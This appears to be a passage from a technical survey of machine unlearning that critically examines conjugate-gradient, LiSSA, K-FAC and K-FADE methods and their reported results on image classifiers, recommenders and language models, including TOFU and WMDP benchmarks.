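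Storing the basis in low precision does less harm. On the model with 160 million weights, Granziol and Juarev kept the Lanczos vectors in bfloat16 and did the scalar arithmetic in 32 bits, with full reorthogonalisation. The spectrum barely changed, and the stored vectors took half the memory. For 200 vectors on a model with 7 billion weights, that would save 2.8 TB. However, they checked the shape of the spectrum, which depends mostly on the outliers and the overall density. An unlearning step divides by the smallest eigenvalues, so it needs its own test, such as comparing the two storage formats on the same forget set.

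## Unlearning methods that use conjugate gradient, and their results

Researchers have used conjugate gradient to remove data from image networks and document classifiers, and a variant of it to remove data from recommender systems. The models are small by current standards, and the largest image network has 11 million weights. Bui and colleagues experimented on Llama-2, which has 6.7 billion weights, but they used gradient descent on a cubic model instead of conjugate gradient. Each method alters the linear system or the step, and these alterations tend to matter more than the solver's accuracy.

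### Removing one participant from a jointly trained model

Mahdavi and colleagues published HF-KCU (Hessian-Free Krylov Causal Unlearning) in May 2026. It is for federated learning, in which several participants, called clients, train one model together without sharing their data. In each round, every client trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a server averages the copies, giving more weight to clients with more data. If a client withdraws, retraining requires all the others to take part again. HF-KCU needs only the clients that hold data to delete:

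1. The server sends out the current weights, and each affected client computes the gradient g of the loss on the data it wants to delete.
2. The client runs k = 10 iterations of conjugate gradient on (H_c + γI)x = g, with γ = 0.01. H_c is the Hessian of the loss on that client's own data.
3. The client takes −x as its proposed weight change and shrinks it if it is longer than 1% of the length of the weight vector.
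4. If several clients are affected, each multiplies its change by its share of their summed gradient lengths. Unaffected clients send zero.
5. The server multiplies each change by the client's share of all the training data and adds the results to the weights.

The fourth step, the "causal" part of the name, is meant to protect clients that never held the deleted data. But the server produces one new weight vector for everyone, so those clients' model changes too. If only one client deletes data, its share is 1 and the weighting has no effect. The fifth step matters more, because for a client with a tenth of the data it lowers the cap on the size of the update from 1% of the weight vector's length to about 0.1%.

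In the main experiment, ten clients with uneven mixtures of classes trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They trained for 20 rounds, with five passes through their own data in each. Mahdavi and colleagues then removed the first client, which held about 10% of the data. The networks in their experiments were a small convolutional network with 188,810 weights, a vision transformer with 3.4 million and a ResNet-18 with 11 million. The results on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, were:

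| Model | Test accuracy | Membership inference on forget set | Speed-up over retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.76% | 0.85 | |
| Retrained | 70.79% | 0.50 | 1 |
| HF-KCU | 71.16% | 0.499 | 47.75 |
| FedEraser | 69.52% | 0.61 | 5 |
| Sharding | 67.80% | 0.58 | 3.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 10.00% | 0.52 | 10 |

FedEraser corrects the model using stored updates from earlier rounds, and gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set for ten passes. A membership inference score of 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance. By these figures, HF-KCU is almost indistinguishable from retraining and far faster, but the algorithm as printed should not be able to produce these results.

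### A step towards the deleted data

When a client withdraws completely, its own data and the forget set are the same, so H_c is H_f. Apart from the cap and the early stopping, the algorithm then computes

Δ = −(n_f/n) (H_f + γI)⁻¹ g_f

The wrong sign makes this a tenth of a damped Newton step for *minimising* the loss on the forget set. In the earlier example of estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, it would move the estimate from 4 to 5.5, towards the deleted 10.

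Reversing the sign would turn this into an unlearning step, but the curvature would still be wrong. The influence and Newton steps both use the retained data's curvature, which shortens them in directions where they would harm the other nine clients. HF-KCU uses H_f, which contains no information about those clients. Suppose the loss has curvature 0.1 on the forget set and 10 on the retain set in some direction. HF-KCU divides the gradient component by 0.11, while the damped influence step divides it by about 9, so HF-KCU moves 82 times as far before the cap applies. The cap then shortens the whole step, including any parts that were the right length.

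In an appendix, Mahdavi and colleagues derive the step using the Hessian of all the clients' data, also with a minus sign, but their algorithm uses the local Hessian instead. They also prove that small errors in the Hessian and gradient, such as a malicious client might cause, lead to a bounded error in the step, provided the Hessian error is smaller than the smallest eigenvalue. Where the loss is nearly flat, that eigenvalue is about 0.01, all of it from damping, so the bound holds only for very small Hessian errors. Replacing the Hessian of ten clients with that of one probably causes an error above this limit even without an attacker.

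### Why ten iterations?

Mahdavi and colleagues write that about ten conjugate gradient iterations are enough for a 1% error when the condition number κ is around 100. However, the convergence bound they quote guarantees an error of at most 27% after ten iterations, and guarantees 1% only after 27 iterations.

The true condition number may also be much higher than 100. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* reports κ = 49,735 on CIFAR-10 with the same damping of 0.01. Its CIFAR-10 classifier was a ResNet-18, one of the networks HF-KCU was meant for. This κ implies a largest eigenvalue of about 500, and the bound gives about 590 iterations. Well-separated large eigenvalues could greatly reduce that number. Mahdavi and colleagues used k = 10 throughout, so their results can't show whether more iterations would have changed anything.

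The paper reports that the speed-up grew as the damping γ was reduced, from 42-fold at γ = 0.1 to 52-fold at 0.01 and 210-fold at 0.001. It attributes the jump to fewer solver iterations, but the algorithm always runs ten, and weaker damping makes a system harder to solve. It also reports that with γ below 0.005, negative eigenvalues often remained and the updates sometimes exploded. Stopping as soon as negative curvature appeared would end the run early and could explain the timing, but the printed algorithm doesn't check for it. The paper also treats a rising residual as a sign of failure, although residuals can rise in a conjugate gradient run that is working properly.

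### Most of the speed-up comes from leaving out the retain set

The 47.75-fold speed-up matches the times for the small convolutional network, which took 1,170 seconds to retrain and 24.5 seconds to unlearn. Counting passes through the data gives a similar ratio, about 45. If the clients have equal amounts of data, retraining nine of them for 20 rounds of five passes takes 9 × 20 × 5 = 900 passes through one client's data. Ten Hessian-vector products on the withdrawing client's data take about as much computation as 20 passes.

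The ratio is this high because the solver never touches the retained data. The Newton step's products would have to cover all nine remaining clients, as the next table shows:

| Data used for the products | Iterations | Equivalent passes through one client's data | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing client | 10 | 20 | 45 |
| Nine remaining clients | 10 | 180 | 5 |
| Nine remaining clients | 27 | 486 | 1.9 |
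| Nine remaining clients | 50 | 900 | 1 |

HF-KCU would be less than twice as fast as retraining if it used the correct Hessian and ran enough iterations for a 1% error at κ = 100. Sampling the retained data could restore some of its speed advantage, but would add sampling error.

### Did the model forget?

Test accuracy can't show whether the unlearning worked, because the original and retrained models differ by less than one percentage point. A method that left the weights unchanged would also have come within a point of the retrained model's accuracy. The standard deviations across runs were 0.59 points for the original model and 0.93 for the retrained one.

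Mahdavi and colleagues try to correct for this with a score called causal faithfulness. It is 1 if the unlearned model's accuracy equals the retrained model's and 0 if it is no closer than the original's. They give HF-KCU a score of 0.38 in the main experiment, but their formula and average accuracies give 0.62. (The gap after unlearning divided by the gap before is 0.38, so someone may have forgotten to subtract it from 1.)

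In the other experiments, which varied the dataset, network, damping and number of clients, the scores all lie between −0.02 and 0.004. Scores this close to zero would be expected if unlearning had barely changed the model's accuracy, and a step of at most 0.1% of the weights' length might well have that effect. Mahdavi and colleagues instead blame the metric, which is unstable because it divides by a small number, but an unstable ratio should scatter widely. However, they may not have calculated every score with the printed formula. In an experiment on a planted backdoor, the formula gives 0.57, but they report 0.0033.

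The membership inference result is harder to dismiss, because the attack's success rate on the forget set fell from 0.85 to 0.499, about the same as for the retrained model. Yet a step that lowers the loss on the forget set should make its examples easier to recognise. The experiments may have used a different formula from the printed one, or the attack may have been sensitive to something other than forgetting. In the ablation study, which removed parts of the method one at a time, every version scored between 0.490 and 0.500. A useful control would be to add a random vector of the same length to the weights. If that also reduced the attack to chance, the score would be weak evidence of unlearning.

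The backdoor experiment is more informative because the original and retrained models behaved very differently. One of the ten clients planted a trigger in half of its data so that the model would assign any image containing it to a chosen class. These were the results:

| Model | Trigger succeeds | Accuracy on clean images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.35% | 72.65% | |
| HF-KCU | 71.37% | 72.61% | 4.34 s |
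| Retrained | 9.64% | 72.58% | 1,868 s |

HF-KCU reduced the backdoor's success rate by about a sixth as much as retraining did. Mahdavi and colleagues recommend it as a first line of defence until there is time to retrain, but the backdoor still works seven times out of ten, which is far from neutralised. Accuracy on clean images doesn't reveal the difference, since all three models are within 0.07 points of one another.

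Several of the paper's figures also contradict each other:

| Quantity | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the retrained model | 71.76% | 70.79% |
| Distance from the retrained weights, divided by their length | 0.032 | 1.409 |
| The same distance without causal weighting | 0.089 | 1.406 |
| Accuracy without the cap on the step | 65.23% | 70.99% |
| Speed-up on ResNet-18 | 82 | 35 |

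In the first row, the abstract gives the original model's accuracy as the retrained model's. The text then states that HF-KCU is 0.60 points below retraining, but the results table shows it 0.37 points above.

The discrepancy in the distances affects the conclusions more. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an increase from 0.032 to 0.089 as evidence that causal weighting works, but the ablation table shows almost no difference. The table's values are also more plausible for separately trained networks. The distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 (about 1.414) times their length, and the weight vectors of networks trained from different random starting weights are often nearly perpendicular. In that case, the distance would be about 1.41 with or without unlearning, so it couldn't measure forgetting.

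The revised paper still contains these contradictions and does not link to any code. Without the code, readers cannot tell whether the wrong sign and the local Hessian are mistakes in the write-up or part of the method that Mahdavi and colleagues tested.

### Removing a topic from a document classifier

Logistic regression fits the theory better. Its loss is convex, and a penalty on large weights makes the Hessian positive definite, so conjugate gradient can't encounter negative curvature. *Delete and Retain* (Goel and Sridhar, 2025) uses conjugate gradient to remove a whole class, such as every article about one topic, from a logistic regression document classifier. The classifier represents each document by the frequencies of up to 50,000 words and has one weight for each word in each class. The dataset with the most classes, the 20 Newsgroups collection of online posts, therefore needs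 at most a million weights.

Goel and Sridhar's method, Hessian Reassignment, uses conjugate gradient to solve Hx = g, where H is the Hessian over all the documents and g is the summed gradient of the deleted class. Conjugate gradient stops at a tolerance of 0.0001 or after 200 iterations. They don't report how many iterations it needed.

For this model, computing the Hessian-vector product HV takes two multiplications by the word-frequency table and doesn't require the Hessian, which would have up to 10¹² entries. The program first multiplies the table by V, a trial set of weight changes, to get a change in score for each document and class. From each change it subtracts the document's average change, weighted by the predicted class probabilities, and it multiplies each result by the probability of its class. It then multiplies by the word frequencies again and adds the penalty's contribution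 to get HV.

After changing the weights, the program switches off the deleted class's output and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. A document from the deleted class then receives the most likely of the other labels. These were the results on 20 Newsgroups, on AG News, which has four categories of news article, and on DBpedia, which has 14 categories of encyclopaedia entry:

| | 20 Newsgroups | AG News | DBpedia |
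|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of original model, all classes | 93.58% | 92.14% | 98.33% |
| Accuracy on retained classes: retrained | 93.73% | 95.65% | 98.43% |
| Hessian Reassignment | 93.15% | 95.04% | 97.55% |
| Random relabelling | 83.45% | 84.58% | 88.46% |
| Attack on deleted class: original | 0.695 | 0.551 | 0.679 |
| Hessian Reassignment | 0.511 | 0.516 | 0.509 |
| Random relabelling | 0.553 | 0.518 | 0.523 |

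Random relabelling gives the deleted documents random labels from the other classes and updates the model on the relabelled documents. Hessian Reassignment gave documents from the deleted class the same new label as the retrained model did about 88% to 90% of the time.

These figures are close to those from retraining, but they don't isolate the contribution of the conjugate gradient step. Switching off one output of the original model, without changing any weights, would by itself give every deleted document its next most likely label and make classification easier by removing one of the choices. Goel and Sridhar don't report results for that simpler procedure.

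Switching off an output also affects the attack, because the attacker sees only the probabilities of the remaining classes. This hides the model's confidence in the deleted document's true class, which is one of the most useful clues to membership. Attack scores also fell for the retained classes, from 0.664 to 0.622 on 20 Newsgroups, even though their documents were not deleted. There is no attack score for the retrained model to compare with.

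The comparison matters because the formula has the same sign problem as HF-KCU. Goel and Sridhar correctly derive the change to the weights as H⁻¹g, but then subtract it instead of adding it. If their program did the same, it moved the weights away from the retrained solution, and switching off the output alone may have produced the good results.

Because H covers all the documents, this is also an influence step, and it could fall well short when one of four classes is removed, as in AG News.

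On DBpedia, the method took about 53 seconds and retraining took about 602, an 11-fold speed-up. Goel and Sridhar retrained from scratch, but this loss has a single minimum, so retraining could start from the existing weights and reach the same solution. That would probably take much less than 602 seconds and, unlike a single influence step, would have no approximation error beyond the optimiser's tolerance. A fair test would compare the influence step with retraining from the existing weights at the same accuracy.

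### Recommender systems

An earlier method, IFRU, gives stronger evidence that a curvature-based step can reproduce retraining, though its solver is not a Krylov method. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) used it in *Recommendation Unlearning via Influence Function* to remove records of users' ratings from recommender systems. IFRU computes its influence step with the Hessian of the loss on all the data, and the step has the correct sign.

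Zhang and colleagues describe their solver as a modified conjugate gradient method. It minimises the same quadratic as conjugate gradient, ½xᵀHx − gᵀx, but uses the neural network optimiser Adam. Adam divides each component of the gradient by a running measure of its recent size. This rescaling generally takes x out of the Krylov subspace, so the convergence bound for conjugate gradient doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues say only that a few iterations were enough.

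On its first iteration, Adam moves every component with a nonzero gradient by nearly the same amount, the learning rate. After a few iterations, the length of x therefore depends heavily on that setting. Zhang and colleagues chose it from values between 1,000 and 50,000 by measuring accuracy on validation data. (The values are so large because the method later divides x by the number of training examples.)

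The experiments used two models, matrix factorisation and LightGCN. Matrix factorisation learns a vector of 32 to 64 numbers for each user and item, and predicts a rating from the inner product of the two vectors. LightGCN also learns these vectors, but mixes each user's vector with those of the items the user has interacted with before making a prediction. Deleting one record changes this mixture, which changes the predictions for the remaining records. IFRU accounts for this by adding to g the gradient of the resulting change in loss. Without that term, the LightGCN results were much further from those of retraining.

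IFRU also reduces the number of unknowns. It scores how strongly the deletion affects each user and item, solves only for the most affected vectors, and leaves the rest unchanged. A user with five records who deletes one gets a score of 1/5, and the scores shrink as they spread to neighbours. The models for BookCrossing, a set of book ratings, had at most about 29 million weights, and leaving at least five sixths of them unchanged hardly affected the accuracy.

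The evaluation was better designed than comparing accuracy after removing ordinary data. Zhang and colleagues reversed the labels of 1% or 2% of the training records, trained on the corrupted data, and then removed those records. Successful unlearning should raise the accuracy, so leaving the model unchanged can't pass for success. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one. The results on Amazon electronics ratings were:

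| Model | Original | Retrained | IFRU | Share of retraining's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, all test data | 0.6192 | 0.6266 | 0.6263 | 96% |
| Matrix factorisation, affected users and items only | 0.6359 | 0.6674 | 0.6608 | 79% |
| LightGCN, all test data | 0.6498 | 0.6524 | 0.6524 | 100% |
| LightGCN, affected users and items only | 0.6661 | 0.6857 | 0.6888 | 116% |

IFRU achieved 88% to 103% of retraining's gain, averaged over three AUC measures, across the two models and two datasets. The second row suggests that removal can be incomplete for the most affected users even when overall accuracy is good.

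Choosing the learning rate by validation accuracy makes the test easier than a real deletion request. Because the corrupted records lower accuracy, the learning rate that gives the best accuracy is likely to remove much of their effect. Validation accuracy can't guide the choice this way when the records are genuine, since removing them usually makes the model slightly worse.

On BookCrossing, IFRU took at most 0.016 seconds for matrix factorisation, compared with 12 to 17 seconds for retraining. For LightGCN, it took at most 0.6 seconds, compared with 121 to 180 seconds for retraining. Much of that speed came from not computing the Hessian explicitly. A version that computed it took 51 seconds for matrix factorisation instead of 0.014 seconds, and gave the same AUC to four decimal places.

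### Reusing an earlier solution

HF-KCU, Hessian Reassignment and IFRU all solve a new system for each request. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis*, from September 2026, proposes solving for one example and reusing the answer for similar ones. Let δ = (H + γI)⁻¹g be the step that removes the first example, with gradient g. To remove a second example, the method moves the weights by

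(α + 1)/(1 − s) × δ, with s = gᵀδ

Here α, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the correlation between the two examples' input features. This takes only a few operations per weight and no further Hessian-vector products.

The formula makes the second step too large. If the second example's gradient is α times the first's, the step should be about α/(1 − s) times δ. For an uncorrelated example (α = 0), that is zero, but the method repeats at least the full first step when s is between 0 and 1. For an exact duplicate with s = 0.01, it moves the weights by 2.02δ instead of about 1.01δ. The excess comes from the estimate of how the second example's gradient changes after the first removal. The derivation multiplies δ by the Hessian of the whole dataset's loss instead of the Hessian of that one example's loss, which adds a full copy of the first example's gradient.

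Similar inputs don't guarantee similar gradients either. With squared error, the gradient of a linear model is the prediction error times the features. Two houses with identical features have a correlation of 1, but their gradients are opposite if one sold for £10,000 more than predicted and the other for £10,000 less. After removing the first house, the method would take about two more steps in the same direction instead of one step back.

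The paper's headline result is an 82-fold speed-up over ordinary influence unlearning, not over retraining, from 169.54 to 2.07 milliseconds per example. The model is a linear regression on eight features. A computer can solve a system that small in microseconds, so most of the 169.54 milliseconds must have been overhead. The paper doesn't name the solver or give an iteration count for any of its models, the largest of which is ResNet-50.

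Its main accuracy measure compares the weights with those from ordinary influence unlearning, again not with a retrained model. It divides each error by the largest error in the experiment, so a score of 91% means the average error was 9% of the largest, whatever its size. In another test, correlation gave the smallest error for 43.2% of 4,950 pairs of examples, more than either of two other similarity measures. This helps choose α but doesn't show that the formula containing α is accurate.

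On CIFAR-10, the method came closest of the three to the retrained model's accuracy, with a score of 0.950 against 0.920 and 0.715. The paper defines a lower membership inference score as better, and the method had the highest of the three, at 0.660 against 0.590 and 0.489. The abstract nevertheless presents this result as evidence of superior forgetting.

Errors also build up over repeated removals. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the distance from the ordinary influence solution grew from 0.5 after five removals to 23.9 after 50. For a convolutional network on clothing images, accuracy on the retained data fell from 87.6% to 76.9% between five and 50 removals. Summing the gradients for a batch of requests and solving once would avoid this buildup.

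## Large language models: sampling the data or approximating the Hessian

A conjugate gradient iteration that uses every training example takes about as much computation as two epochs (passes through the data) of training. So k iterations take less computation than retraining only if the original run lasted more than 2k epochs. For a classifier trained for 200 epochs, the limit is 99 iterations, but for a language model trained for one epoch, even a single iteration takes more computation than retraining.

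Sampling relaxes this limit. If each of k iterations uses a fraction s of the data, 2ks has to be below the number of epochs. With one epoch and 100 iterations, each iteration must use less than 0.5% of the data. For a model trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), that is just under five billion tokens per iteration. The limit is more of a problem for small fine-tuning sets. If a model is fine-tuned for five epochs on 4,000 examples, each of 100 iterations must use fewer than 100 examples, which may be too few to estimate the curvature over the full set well.

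The alternative to sampling the data is to replace the Hessian with an approximation that can be inverted without iterating. Sampling makes the estimate of the curvature noisy, while the usual approximations leave out many of the interactions between weights.

### Why conjugate gradient needs the same sample throughout

Conjugate gradient updates its residual by subtracting αHp from the previous one instead of recomputing it. The result equals g − Hx only if every product so far used the same H. If the data sample used to compute H changes between iterations, the residual mixes several matrices, which affects both the next step length and the next direction.

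Suppose the full-data Hessian H is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and g = (1, 1), so the solution of Hx = g is (0.1, 1). A conjugate gradient program alternates between two samples, whose Hessians have diagonal entries (12, 0.9) and (8, 1.1). After two iterations, x is (0.094, 0.963), close to the solution, but the program's residual is (−0.38, −0.03) while the true residual is (0.06, 0.04). The third iteration uses the program's residual and moves x to (0.064, 0.973), which increases the squared energy-norm error eightfold.

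If the program keeps the first sample throughout, it reaches (0.083, 1.11) in two iterations and stops. This point solves the sample's equation exactly, but compared with the full-data solution, its first coordinate is 17% too small and its second is 11% too large. A larger sample can reduce this error, but more iterations can't.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) write in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that conjugate gradient is less common for influence functions on neural networks because it is "inherently a full-batch algorithm". However, it strictly needs only a fixed matrix, which a fixed sample of the data can provide.

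A fixed sample can miss curvature entirely. If moving the weights in some direction doesn't change the outputs on the sample, the sample's Gauss-Newton matrix has zero curvature in that direction, even if the other retained examples would add some. The solver then divides by the damping γ alone. With γ = 0.01 and a true curvature of 1, the step in that direction is 101 times as long as it should be.

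### LiSSA accepts a new sample at every step

LiSSA (the linear time stochastic second-order algorithm) draws a new batch B of training examples at each step and updates x by

x ← x − η[(G_B + γI)x − g]

where G_B is the Gauss-Newton matrix of the batch and η is the step size. This is stochastic gradient descent on the quadratic that conjugate gradient minimises. It keeps no earlier directions or residuals, so a new batch can't invalidate them. Each batch is also independent of the current x, so the average of x over many runs follows full-data gradient descent exactly.

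Papers often print the recursion as x ← g + (I − η(G_B + γI))x, which converges to 1/η times the solution, so Grosse and colleagues multiply the final x by η. Omitting this factor doesn't affect the ranking of training examples, but in unlearning, with η = 0.0005, it would make the weight change 2,000 times too large.

A single run can diverge even when the average over runs converges. Suppose a model has 100 weights, and each training example has a curvature of 100 along one weight and none along the others, with the examples spread evenly over the weights. The average Hessian is then the identity matrix. With η = 0.5, negligible damping and one example per batch, the error averaged over runs halves at every step. But in a single run, the error along a given weight stays the same in 99 steps out of 100 and is multiplied by −49 in the other, so the average squared error grows 25-fold per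 step. With 100 examples per batch, the average squared error halves at every step instead.

*Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) turns this into a rule for choosing the step size, batch size and number of steps. The step size η should be at most 1/(λ_max + γ), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue and γ is the damping term. The batch size should be at least C times the trace of the Gauss-Newton matrix (the sum of its eigenvalues) divided by λ_max, with C around 2. For a language model, the batch size counts tokens, assuming that gradients from different tokens in a sequence are mostly uncorrelated. The number of steps should be about 2/(γη).

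Both the trace and λ_max can be estimated from matrix-vector products with random vectors. With damping of γ = 5, the rule gave these settings:

| Model | Weights | λ_max | η | Minimum batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 270 | 0.003 | 100 images | 150 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 780 | 0.001 | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama | 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
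| Mistral | 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

For all three language models, a batch of one ordinary text sequence is large enough to satisfy the rule. Klochkov and Liu could run LiSSA on 7-billion-weight models with four A100 GPUs. They estimated each product from three forward passes and one backward pass, which takes somewhat less computation than two gradients.

Damping keeps the number of steps manageable. For Llama, reducing γ from 5 to 0.01 would raise the number from 1,000 to about 320,000. But with γ = 5, the solution keeps only a sixth of the undamped step along a direction of curvature 1. Taking more steps doesn't remove the sampling noise. Larger batches reduce it, but they don't reduce the number of steps needed.

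Klochkov and Liu checked the batch rule on ResNet-18. They ran LiSSA for 1,000 steps with batches of 200, 100 and 10 images, and averaged ten runs for the smallest size so that the average used as much data as one run with batches of 100. The two larger sizes still converged faster than the smallest.

They also compared LiSSA's predictions with the results of fine-tuning ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 to change the weight of one training image, while penalising changes to the other outputs and to the weights. For some images the predicted and fine-tuned effects agreed, and for others both were close to zero. In a third group both were large but didn't match, probably because fine-tuning had moved the weights too far for the quadratic approximation. This third group is the most relevant to unlearning, which often needs large changes.

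Curvature still matters under heavy damping. Klochkov and Liu computed OPT's gradients for ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each. Gradients of unrelated sentences tended to point in similar directions. Multiplying by the damped inverse removed much of this overlap, while a sentence stayed closer to its own paraphrase than to unrelated sentences. This suggests that correcting for curvature helps confine unlearning to the text it is meant to affect.

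LiSSA and conjugate gradient can be compared roughly using Llama with γ = 5, where κ is about 321. The worst-case bound for conjugate gradient guarantees an error of at most 10% after 27 iterations, compared with 1,000 steps for LiSSA. With 2,048 tokens per batch, LiSSA would process about two million tokens in total. Conjugate gradient has to process its whole sample in every iteration, so the same computation would allow 27 iterations on a fixed sample of about 76,000 tokens. The better choice depends on how well those 76,000 tokens represent the curvature of the retained data, which Klochkov and Liu did not test.

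### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces the Gauss-Newton matrix with small matrices that a computer can store and invert. It works layer by layer. Suppose a layer multiplies an input vector a of length M by a P-by-M weight matrix W to produce s = Wa. The method has four steps:

1. **Separate the layers.** K-FAC sets the curvature between weights in different layers to zero, leaving one block per layer.
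2. **Collect two vectors per token.** The program runs the model, draws an output from the model's own predicted probabilities, and backpropagates. It records the layer's input a and the gradient with respect to s, called b. The layer's weight gradient is the product baᵀ. For a language model with the usual cross-entropy loss, averaging the products of these weight gradients' entries gives the Gauss-Newton block. Using the true next token instead of a drawn one would give a different matrix.
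3. **Average separately.** The program averages aaᵀ to get an M-by-M matrix A, and bbᵀ to get a P-by-P matrix S. K-FAC treats a and b as independent, so the block becomes the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, which consists of one copy of S for each entry of A, multiplied by that entry.
4. **Invert the factors.** To apply the inverse to a gradient, the program arranges the layer's part of g as a P-by-M matrix V and computes S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

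K-FAC's independence assumption can be badly wrong, as a layer with one weight shows. If a = 2 and b = 0 on half the tokens, and a = 0 and b = 2 on the rest, the true curvature is the average of a²b², which is 0. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of b² and gets 4. If a and b are both 2 on half the tokens and both 0 on the rest, the true curvature is 8, but K-FAC still gives 4.

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) partly fixes this by replacing K-FAC's eigenvalues. It computes the eigenvectors of A and S, which together determine those of A ⊗ S, then makes a second pass through the data to measure the average squared gradient along each eigenvector of A ⊗ S. These averages become the new eigenvalues. In the one-weight example, EK-FAC gives the correct 0 and 8. It keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors, which may be wrong in larger layers. To apply the damped inverse, the program rotates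 the gradient into the eigenvector basis, divides each component by its new eigenvalue plus γ, and rotates back.

The second pass also helps with long sequences, where a weight's gradient is a sum over tokens. The curvature would grow in proportion to the number of tokens T if the token gradients were independent, and as T² if they were identical, which is a 512-fold difference for 512 tokens. Grosse and colleagues fitted A and S as if tokens were independent, but used gradients of whole sequences in the second pass.

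A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, and its exact Gauss-Newton block has 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries. K-FAC stores 285 million numbers and EK-FAC stores 352 million, or 5.25 per weight. Conjugate gradient keeps four vectors, or four numbers per weight. Finding the eigenvectors takes computation that grows as M³ + P³ for a layer with M inputs and P outputs, in addition to the passes through the data.

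Once fitted, the approximation works for any gradient and any damping until the weights change. The same break-even limit applies to fitting. Computing the factors takes one pass over the data and the eigenvalue correction takes another, so for a model trained for one epoch, EK-FAC also has to be fitted on a sample.

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest model previously used with influence functions was a vision transformer with 300 million. They included only the weights of the feed-forward layers, and for the largest models they split each layer's curvature into further blocks to save memory. They reported that EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and computed inverse-Hessian-vector products orders of magnitude faster. They wanted to find which training sequences had shaped a model's answers, and did not unlearn any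 of them. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) computed influence scores for a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, using random projection to compress each gradient. Their method also produces scores instead of a weight change.

### K-FADE

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, used K-FAC to change the weights. Their method, K-FADE (K-FAC for Distribution Erasure), fits an approximate Gauss-Newton matrix Ĝ_r on retained text, computes a gradient g on the forget set, and applies

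Δ = ρx / √(gᵀx), where (Ĝ_r + γI)x = g

The step has the correct plus sign, and with cross-entropy as the forget-set loss it has the same direction as a damped Newton step. The two differ in length because the user sets the length of this step by choosing ρ, while the length of the Newton step comes from an estimate of what retraining would do.

Dividing by √(gᵀx) lets ρ limit how much the step changes the model's predictions on retained text. For small steps, this change, measured by KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), is about ½ΔᵀĜ_rΔ, which the scaling keeps to at most ρ²/2. Within that limit, K-FADE moves in the direction that raises the forget-set loss fastest. The scaling also keeps the step from becoming extremely large when the damping is tiny. McKinney and colleagues used γ between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁸, which gives the flattest directions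 the most weight.

Their first test was TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors that Bui and colleagues also used. They took a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights that had been fine-tuned on all the authors, and used one K-FAC step to remove 10% of the authors. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how probable correct answers are, relative to plausible wrong ones, under the unlearned and retrained models. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference between the two models. Model utility combines several measures of performance on other questions.

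| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE on retain set | ROUGE on forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| SOUL | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

SimNPO and gradient difference are first-order methods that raise the loss on the forget set and are designed to preserve other behaviour. K-FADE's forget quality was far higher than theirs. When McKinney and colleagues removed 5% of the authors, K-FADE again scored highest, with 0.87 against 0.63 for SimNPO.

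But by ROUGE, K-FADE's answers about the retained authors matched the reference answers only about half as well as the retrained model's did. On the forget set, one of K-FADE's answers broke down into repetitions of an author's first name, while the retrained model gave a fluent wrong answer. For each method, the table also shows the run with the highest product of forget quality and utility. Computing forget quality requires the retrained model, so nobody could choose ρ this way for a real deletion request.

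### Suppressing dangerous knowledge

The second test had no retrained model for comparison. WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) uses multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its forget sets are documents on relevant topics, which may not be the ones the model learned from. McKinney and colleagues applied K-FADE to Zephyr, another model with 7 billion weights. They took four steps for biology and four for cybersecurity, changed only the feed-forward weights in layers 3 to 6, and refitted EK-FAC before each step. Instead of cross-entropy, they raised the log-odds against each token in the documents, which worked better over many steps.

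| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) | Fluency out of 10 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |

RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on the forget set, and ELM trains the model to give harmless text there. Guessing scores 25% on these four-choice questions, so all three methods removed most of the measured knowledge. The last column shows how much each model's predictions changed on answers to 30,000 ordinary instructions that K-FADE had not used to fit its curvature. K-FADE changed them least, by 45% less than RMU. Despite this low average, the K-FADE model still had some severe failures. It produced gibberish when asked a textbook biology question, how a virus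 enters a host cell.

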